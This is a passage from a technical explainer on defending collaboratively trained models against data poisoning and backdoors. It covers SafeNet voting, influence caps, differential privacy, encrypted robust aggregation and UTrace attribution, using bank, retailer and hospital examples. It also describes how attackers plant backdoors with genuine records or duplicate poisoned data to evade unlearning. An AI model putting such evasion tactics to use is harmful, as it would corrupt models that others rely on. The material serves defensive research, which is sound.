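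Waiwitlikhit and colleagues name data poisoning as one of the two main limitations of ZkAudit, since the proof starts from whatever table the company committed to. (The other is that it reveals the model's architecture.)

### Signatures from the source

The signatures in Cerebro and Arc show who submitted a dataset, but not whether the data is true. A signature from whoever made the original record is stronger evidence. A laboratory could sign each blood test before sending it to the hospital, and a payment company could sign each card payment before sending it to the retailer. The hospital or retailer then couldn't change a result or an amount without invalidating the signature. The signature also has to cover the patient's or customer's identity, or the hospital or retailer could attach a genuine record to the wrong person.

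Checking thousands of separate signatures under MPC would take a lot of computation if each check involved a hash, the operation that made one of the older methods in Lycklama and colleagues' comparison so slow. The payment company could reduce that computation by committing to a whole month of payments and signing the commitment once. The servers could then check the retailer's table with a method like Arc's. A single commitment for the month would also stop the retailer from leaving out payments it doesn't like, which separate signatures would allow. If the model uses a calculated column, such as average monthly spending, the servers should calculate it themselves from the signed payments.

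Signatures can't correct a false measurement. If the laboratory's machine reads 10% too high, every result will be wrong despite its valid signature. Signatures also cover only what the signer saw. A payment company normally knows the amount, the date and the shop, but not what was in the basket. It could vouch for a customer's total spending by card, but the retailer would still have to be trusted about the gift card and the seeds.

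Even with a signature on the whole basket, the retailer could still plant its backdoor using only true records. It could pick 100 customers who have paid off their furniture and sell each of them a gift card and a packet of seeds for a penny in the same week.

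## Limiting each contributor's influence and tracing a poisoned model to its source

No check of the data can catch a retailer that plants its backdoor by really selling gift cards and seeds for a penny, because the sales happened. Other defences limit how much any one contributor can change the model's predictions, whether or not its data is true. If a bad prediction still gets through, the participants can try to work out whose data caused it. Most research on both approaches is about horizontally partitioned data like the hospitals'.

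### A vote among separately trained models

SafeNet, the defence that Chaudhari and colleagues propose, trains no joint model at all:

1. Each owner sets aside a tenth of its data for validation and trains a model on the rest, on its own machines and without encryption.
2. It splits the model and the validation data into shares and sends them to the servers.
3. The servers pool the validation data and measure every model's accuracy on it under MPC. They exclude any model that does not exceed an agreed threshold.
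4. For each new case, the remaining models make their predictions under MPC, and the servers return the class with the most votes.

An owner can submit any model, even one it never trained, but it still has only one vote. The filter in step 3 removes models that perform poorly, but a backdoored model passes because it classifies ordinary validation data correctly. The voting therefore has to limit the backdoor's effect. This doesn't require detecting the backdoor, which is an advantage because, as Chaudhari and colleagues note, other researchers have described backdoors that no defence can detect.

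The vote works only if enough of the models are honest and reasonably accurate. Suppose *t* of *m* owners are poisoned and each honest model is wrong with probability at most *p*. The analysis requires

$$t<\frac{m(1-2p)}{2(1-p)}$$

This comes from counting wrong votes. In the worst case, all *t* poisoned models are wrong, and the honest ones add $(m-t)p$ wrong votes on average. The total has to stay below half of *m*.

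Chaudhari and colleagues work through an example with ten owners, two of them poisoned, and a filter threshold of 0.3. The two poisoned models cast two wrong votes, so the eight honest ones must cast fewer than three wrong votes on average, which requires each to have an error rate below 3/8, or 0.375. The filter allows a higher error rate. An honest model passes if it gets 30% of the pooled validation rows right, so even if it fails on every row from the poisoned owners, its error rate on the other rows can be as high as 0.625. About ten validation rows per owner are enough. In the experiment with these settings, the filter excluded no honest model, and the backdoor was no more successful with three poisoned owners than with two.

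An error rate just below the limit still gives a poor model. If the honest models' errors are independent and a tie counts as a failure, ten owners' models, two of them poisoned, reach a correct majority in 96% of cases when each honest model errs 10% of the time, in 80% when each errs 20% of the time, and in only about 37% when the error rate is just below 37.5%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same difficult cases. With many classes, however, the wrong votes may be spread over several of them and do less harm.

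The guarantee for a single prediction needs no assumption about error rates. If the winning class has $c_1$ votes and the runner-up has $c_2$, the prediction withstands

$$t=\left\lceil\frac{c_1-c_2}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

poisoned owners. Suppose twenty hospitals vote 16 to 4 that a patient will need readmission. Five changed votes would make it 11 to 9, with the same result, and it takes a sixth to produce a tie. This holds for any input, including one with a trigger.

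In practice, the poisoned models are already among the voters, but the argument also works in reverse. If the vote is 16 to 4 and at most five of the twenty models are poisoned, replacing them with honest models would not change the answer. A hospital could therefore rely on a vote of 16 to 4 and ask a doctor to review a vote of 11 to 9, which isn't guaranteed against even one poisoned model.

### What the vote achieves and what it costs

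The table compares the success rates of backdoors and targeted attacks of the kinds described earlier, with one poisoned owner.

| Data and attack | One joint model | SafeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes, backdoor | 100% | 0% |
| Clothes, targeted, high-confidence images | 100% | 0% |
| Clothes, targeted, low-confidence images | 100% | 32% |
| Ones and sevens, targeted, low-confidence images | 94% | 21% |
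| All ten digits, backdoor | 100% | 4% |

Low-confidence images are harder to defend because the honest models already disagree about them, so a single vote can decide the result. For images of ones and sevens, the backdoor still failed when nine of the twenty owners were poisoned.

SafeNet also makes training much faster. With four servers and active security, ten epochs of training the clothing network take 3.9 hours under MPC, while SafeNet's filtering takes six minutes. This excludes the owners' own training, which is fast because it uses plain data. Each prediction takes longer, 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, because the servers have to run every model. The participants could make about 600,000 predictions before the extra prediction time exceeded the time saved in training.

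The slowdown shrinks to a factor of 1.6 if all owners start from the same public network and retrain only its last layer, because the servers then run the shared layers only once. But a backdoor in the public network would carry over to every model that votes.

The vote can also be less accurate than a joint model. With ten owners, SafeNet classified 62.8% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 65% for a network trained on the combined data. The share it was guaranteed to classify correctly fell to 51.9% with one poisoned owner and 39.8% with two.

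The loss is far worse when the owners' data differ greatly. In a test where the categories were spread very unevenly across the owners, the local models averaged 17% accuracy on the pooled validation data, and the vote no longer protected against attacks. Chaudhari and colleagues advise against SafeNet in such cases. A group that included a children's hospital and a geriatric clinic might have this problem, but it would find out within minutes and could switch to ordinary training under MPC.

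### Why the bank and the retailer cannot outvote each other

Chaudhari and colleagues tested SafeNet only with data owners who hold the same columns. Its design implies that it would not work for the loan project, though they ran no experiment that shows this. The retailer has no labels, so it cannot train a model to submit, and even if it could, only two models would vote.

Disagreement between these models would also be weaker evidence of poisoning. Twenty hospital models predict the same thing from the same kind of data, so a model that often disagrees with the rest is suspect. The bank's model would use an applicant's income and the retailer's would use spending habits, so the two should disagree about an applicant who is poor but thrifty, even if neither has been poisoned.

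The retailer's columns run through every row, so there are no untouched rows to fall back on. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) gives the example of a sensor network, in which someone who controls a single sensor can alter every row, both in training and in use, but defences designed for false rows typically give guarantees only if less than 1% of the rows are poisoned.

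Hammoudeh and Lowd also show that voting can work across columns under certain conditions. They divide the columns into groups and train a separate model on each group, using all the labels. A false column then affects only one vote, so a prediction cannot change unless the number of false columns exceeds half the vote gap between the top two classes. Their main analysis assumes an attacker who changes features but not labels, which fits a feature holder. On weather records, the guarantee for the median prediction covered false values in any four columns.

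A vertical project could adapt this by training a separate model on each company's columns. The bank would secret-share its labels, the servers would train all the models, and each company would have one vote, however many columns it supplied. With the bank and ten suppliers, a vote of 9 to 2 would stand even if three of the companies were dishonest. But no model would see income and spending together, so the vote would miss any pattern that depends on both. The bank's model, probably the best of the eleven, would count no more than the worst. The method still wouldn't protect a bank that has only one retailer as a partner.

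### Capping the retailer's share of the score

If the retailer can't be outvoted, the bank can still limit how far the retailer moves a prediction. In a logistic regression, the bank could train its own weights first and keep them fixed. The servers would then train the retailer's weights, always keeping the amount they add to the bank's score between −1 and 1.

In the earlier example of false features, the retailer entered 100 for an applicant and added 20 to the score. With the cap, it could add only 1. An applicant with a score of −2 from the bank's columns has a 12% predicted probability of repayment, and the retailer could raise this to 27% at most. It could still change the predicted outcome for a borderline applicant, for example by raising a score of −0.5 to 0.5 and the probability from 38% to 62%.

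The cap limits true information just as much as false information, so a retailer with strong evidence that someone will default could not fully convey it. The bank would have to measure how much accuracy it loses at different caps. Fixing the bank's weights first matters because in ordinary joint training, false retail columns also change the weights of the bank's columns, and no cap would limit that change. The same arrangement works in a neural network only if the network keeps the two companies' data separate until the final sum.

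The bank can also compare the joint model with a model trained without the retailer. Their decisions will differ for some applicants even if the retailer is honest, because its data adds information. The comparison is more useful once the bank knows how the loans turned out. For example, if the joint model approves 50 applicants whom the bank's own model would have rejected, and gives them an average default probability of 5%, two or three of them should default. If fifteen do, the joint model has badly underestimated the risk for applicants whose approval depended on the retailer's data.

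This test needs no access to the retailer's records and works no matter how the retailer cheated. But the bank has to make the loans first and wait for the defaults. A backdoor that the retailer uses for only two or three customers would probably go unnoticed.

### Why noise for single rows does not limit the retailer

*Differential privacy* guarantees that a model depends very little on any one person's data. Formally, changing one row of the training data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Training programs usually achieve this by limiting each row's effect on the gradient and adding random noise. The guarantee is meant for privacy, but it also limits poisoning because the same bound applies to false rows.

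The limit weakens quickly as the number of false rows grows, because the factor for *k* rows is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, one row can change the probability of an outcome by about 11%, but 100 rows can change it by a factor of 22,000, so the limit no longer offers any protection. The retailer supplies part of all 60,000 rows, so its factor is $e^{6000}$. The Visa system described earlier, which scales down each customer's gradient and adds noise, therefore limits the effect of a single customer but not the effect of a company whose data contributes to every customer's gradient.

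A differential privacy guarantee can also cover everything an owner contributes. In SafeNet, replacing one owner's model moves at most one vote from one class to another. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $2/\varepsilon$ to the vote counts makes a prediction differentially private for the whole owner. For $\varepsilon=1$, the noise changes each count by an average of two votes, up or down, which would rarely overturn a vote of 16 to 4. With this noise, however, the guarantee against poisoned owners holds only with a certain probability.

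Applying the same guarantee to the retailer would keep the model almost the same whatever the retailer submits, so even honest purchase records would have almost no effect on it. SafeNet can strictly limit each hospital's influence and still produce a useful model because nineteen others supply the same kind of information, but the bank has no substitute for the retailer's columns.

### Filtering updates that nobody can read

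In federated learning, the hospitals would submit updates to a shared model instead of submitting finished models. If the central server can read the updates, it can apply one of several established rules to limit the harm from false updates. *Krum* selects the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. The *trimmed mean* discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. *FLTrust* gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as one the server computed from a small clean dataset.

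None of these rules works directly on encrypted updates. Participants can prove that a hidden update is not too long, but Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *ByzSFL* that length limits have been only moderately effective. In their system, each participant calculates its own FLTrust weight and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the calculation is correct.

In *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning*, Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) instead let a randomly chosen committee of participants apply the aggregation rule to secret-shared updates. The committee uses actively secure MPC and is large enough that most of its members are almost certainly honest. Their example is a group of banks that want to detect fraud together but will break the protocol if they profit from it. The committee guarantees that the rule runs correctly, but Franzese and colleagues say that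 how well this protects the model depends on the rule.

Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVEFL*, avoid most of the computation on hidden numbers by disguising the numbers and then comparing them in the open:

1. Two or more servers jointly generate an encrypted random number *r* that none of them knows.
2. Each hospital multiplies its update by the encrypted *r*, divides the result among the servers, and publishes commitments to the update.
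3. The servers compute the differences between the hospitals' updates on the ciphertexts and decrypt them together. They see each difference multiplied by *r*.
4. They check each other's results against the commitments. If a check fails, an honest server refuses to continue.
5. They apply the agreed rule to the disguised numbers.

Suppose five hospitals update a single parameter with the values 10, 11, 13, 16 and 50, and at most one of them is dishonest. In this case, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The scores are 10, 5, 13, 34 and 2,525, so it selects the update of 11. If *r* is 7, the scores visible to the servers are 49 times as large: 490, 245, 637, 1,666 and 123,725. The second score is still the lowest, so the servers select the same update without access to any of the updates' values.

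The scheme needs at least one honest server, and the participants have to assume a maximum number of dishonest hospitals. FLTrust also needs the clean dataset. The servers learn the relative distances between updates, because the disguise preserves them. A hospital that colludes with a server could also try to work out *r* by dividing a disguised number by the true one. Kasyap and colleagues add a small random amount to each disguised number to prevent this. But the amount has to be too small to change the order of the numbers, so the colluders could probably still estimate *r* closely.

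In tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy was around 90% without an attack and only slightly lower when 40% of the participants were dishonest. Some of the dishonest participants were trying to plant backdoors, however, and accuracy is a poor measure of whether they succeeded. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that backdoors and false updates have defeated both Krum and the trimmed mean. For 200 participants and 100,000 parameters, Krum required 26 gigabytes of communication and FLTrust 0.5, because Krum compares every pair of updates.

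These rules compare updates to the same parameters, so they can't be used with the bank and the retailer, which update different ones. The distance between a gradient for the income weight and one for the gift-card weight is meaningless.

### Scoring the owners after a bad prediction

After a poisoned model makes a bad prediction, UTrace, the tool by Rose and colleagues, ranks the data owners by how likely they are to have caused it. The ranking is based on the idea that a poisoned training row must have pushed the model towards that prediction.

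During training, the servers save the model at several points, or *checkpoints*, together with the gradient of every training row. Someone later reports a bad prediction $\hat z$, consisting of the input and the wrong class. The servers compute the gradient that training on $\hat z$ would have produced and compare it with the gradient of each training row *z*:

$$I(z,\hat z)=\sum_t \eta_t\,\cos\bigl(g_t(z),\,g_t(\hat z)\bigr)$$

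Here $g_t$ is the gradient at checkpoint *t* and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The cosine is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the bad prediction has the gradient (3, 4), a row with the gradient (6, 8) gets a cosine of 1 and a row with (4, −3) gets 0.

An owner's score is the average of its highest row scores, usually the top 32 in the experiments with photographs. If the average covered all rows, a few poisoned ones would barely change it. For example, if 50 of an owner's 5,000 rows are poisoned and score 0.9 each, and the rest score 0, the average over all rows is 0.009, while the average of the top 32 is 0.9.

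Rose and colleagues compared UTrace with an older approach called *unlearning*, which adjusts the model to forget one owner's data and checks whether the bad prediction goes away. They set the thresholds so that each method would accuse about one honest owner in a thousand. The table shows the share of malicious owners each method identified on CIFAR-10 with ten owners.

| Attack | UTrace, one malicious owner | UTrace, four | Unlearning, one | Unlearning, four |
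|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger, false labels | 99.8% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| False labels for a group of similar pictures | 72% | 24% | 92% | 2% |
| Slightly altered pictures, true labels, one target | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Slightly altered pictures, true labels, trigger | 35% | 0.2% | 79% | 9% |

In the first row, unlearning accused up to 2.5% of honest owners. An attacker can also exploit it by spreading the poison. If two owners hold the same poisoned data, forgetting one of them leaves the backdoor in place. Rose and colleagues prove that even retraining from scratch without one owner fails in this case if the model is flexible enough to fit both the clean and the poisoned data. UTrace scores each row of data separately, so copies elsewhere don't lower a row's score. In an attack on a malware detector, UTrace found 98.4% of the malicious owners, while unlearning found 5.9%.

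Both methods do badly when the labels are correct, but UTrace's ranking is still useful. In the attack on a single target, UTrace always ranked a malicious owner first, even when there were four malicious owners, although the scores were too low to support an accusation. An investigator could start with the top-ranked owner, but a contract penalty would need better evidence.

### What a trace reveals and what it requires

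UTrace ranks the owners but keeps the scores of individual rows secret, because those scores could reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The trace needs only the stored gradients, so the owners don't have to take part or even keep their data, unlike in audits based on commitments. For the photographs, the servers reduce each gradient to 64 numbers, which they store as secret shares.

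Preparing these gradients for CIFAR-10 took 374 hours with passive security and 1,372 hours (57 days) with active security, though Rose and colleagues say this is only a fraction of the time needed to train the network under MPC. An actively secure trace then took three to four minutes on a fast local network and about six hours over a slow connection.

UTrace assumes that fewer than half the owners are malicious and that whoever reports a bad prediction is honest, since a false report could incriminate an innocent owner. As with Arc's audits, tracing starts only after somebody becomes suspicious.

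### Tracing a bad loan to a column

UTrace assigns every training row to one owner. In the loan project, each row belongs to both companies, so a suspicious row does not show which one is responsible. A feature holder also cannot change the labels, so its attacks resemble those in the bottom half of the table.

For logistic regression, the comparison could be split by column. The similarity between two customers' gradients depends on multiplying their values in each column and adding the products. Suppose a borrower who defaulted and a suspicious training row both have a 1 in the bank's column and a 5 in the retailer's. The bank's column contributes 1 to the sum and the retailer's contributes 25, so the retailer's data accounts for nearly all of the similarity. In a project with ten feature holders, this might show whose columns led to the bad loan. Rose and colleagues did not test this,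 and an honest column that predicts repayment well would produce the same pattern.

With only one retailer, the bank already knows whom to suspect and needs to find out whether the suspicion is justified. The most useful result would be a list of the training rows that resemble the bad loan in the retailer's columns. The list would reveal the kind of detail that UTrace keeps secret, so only an outside auditor should see it. The auditor could compare those rows with the till receipts. If the retailer really sold the gift cards and seeds, the receipts will also show that it charged a penny for them.
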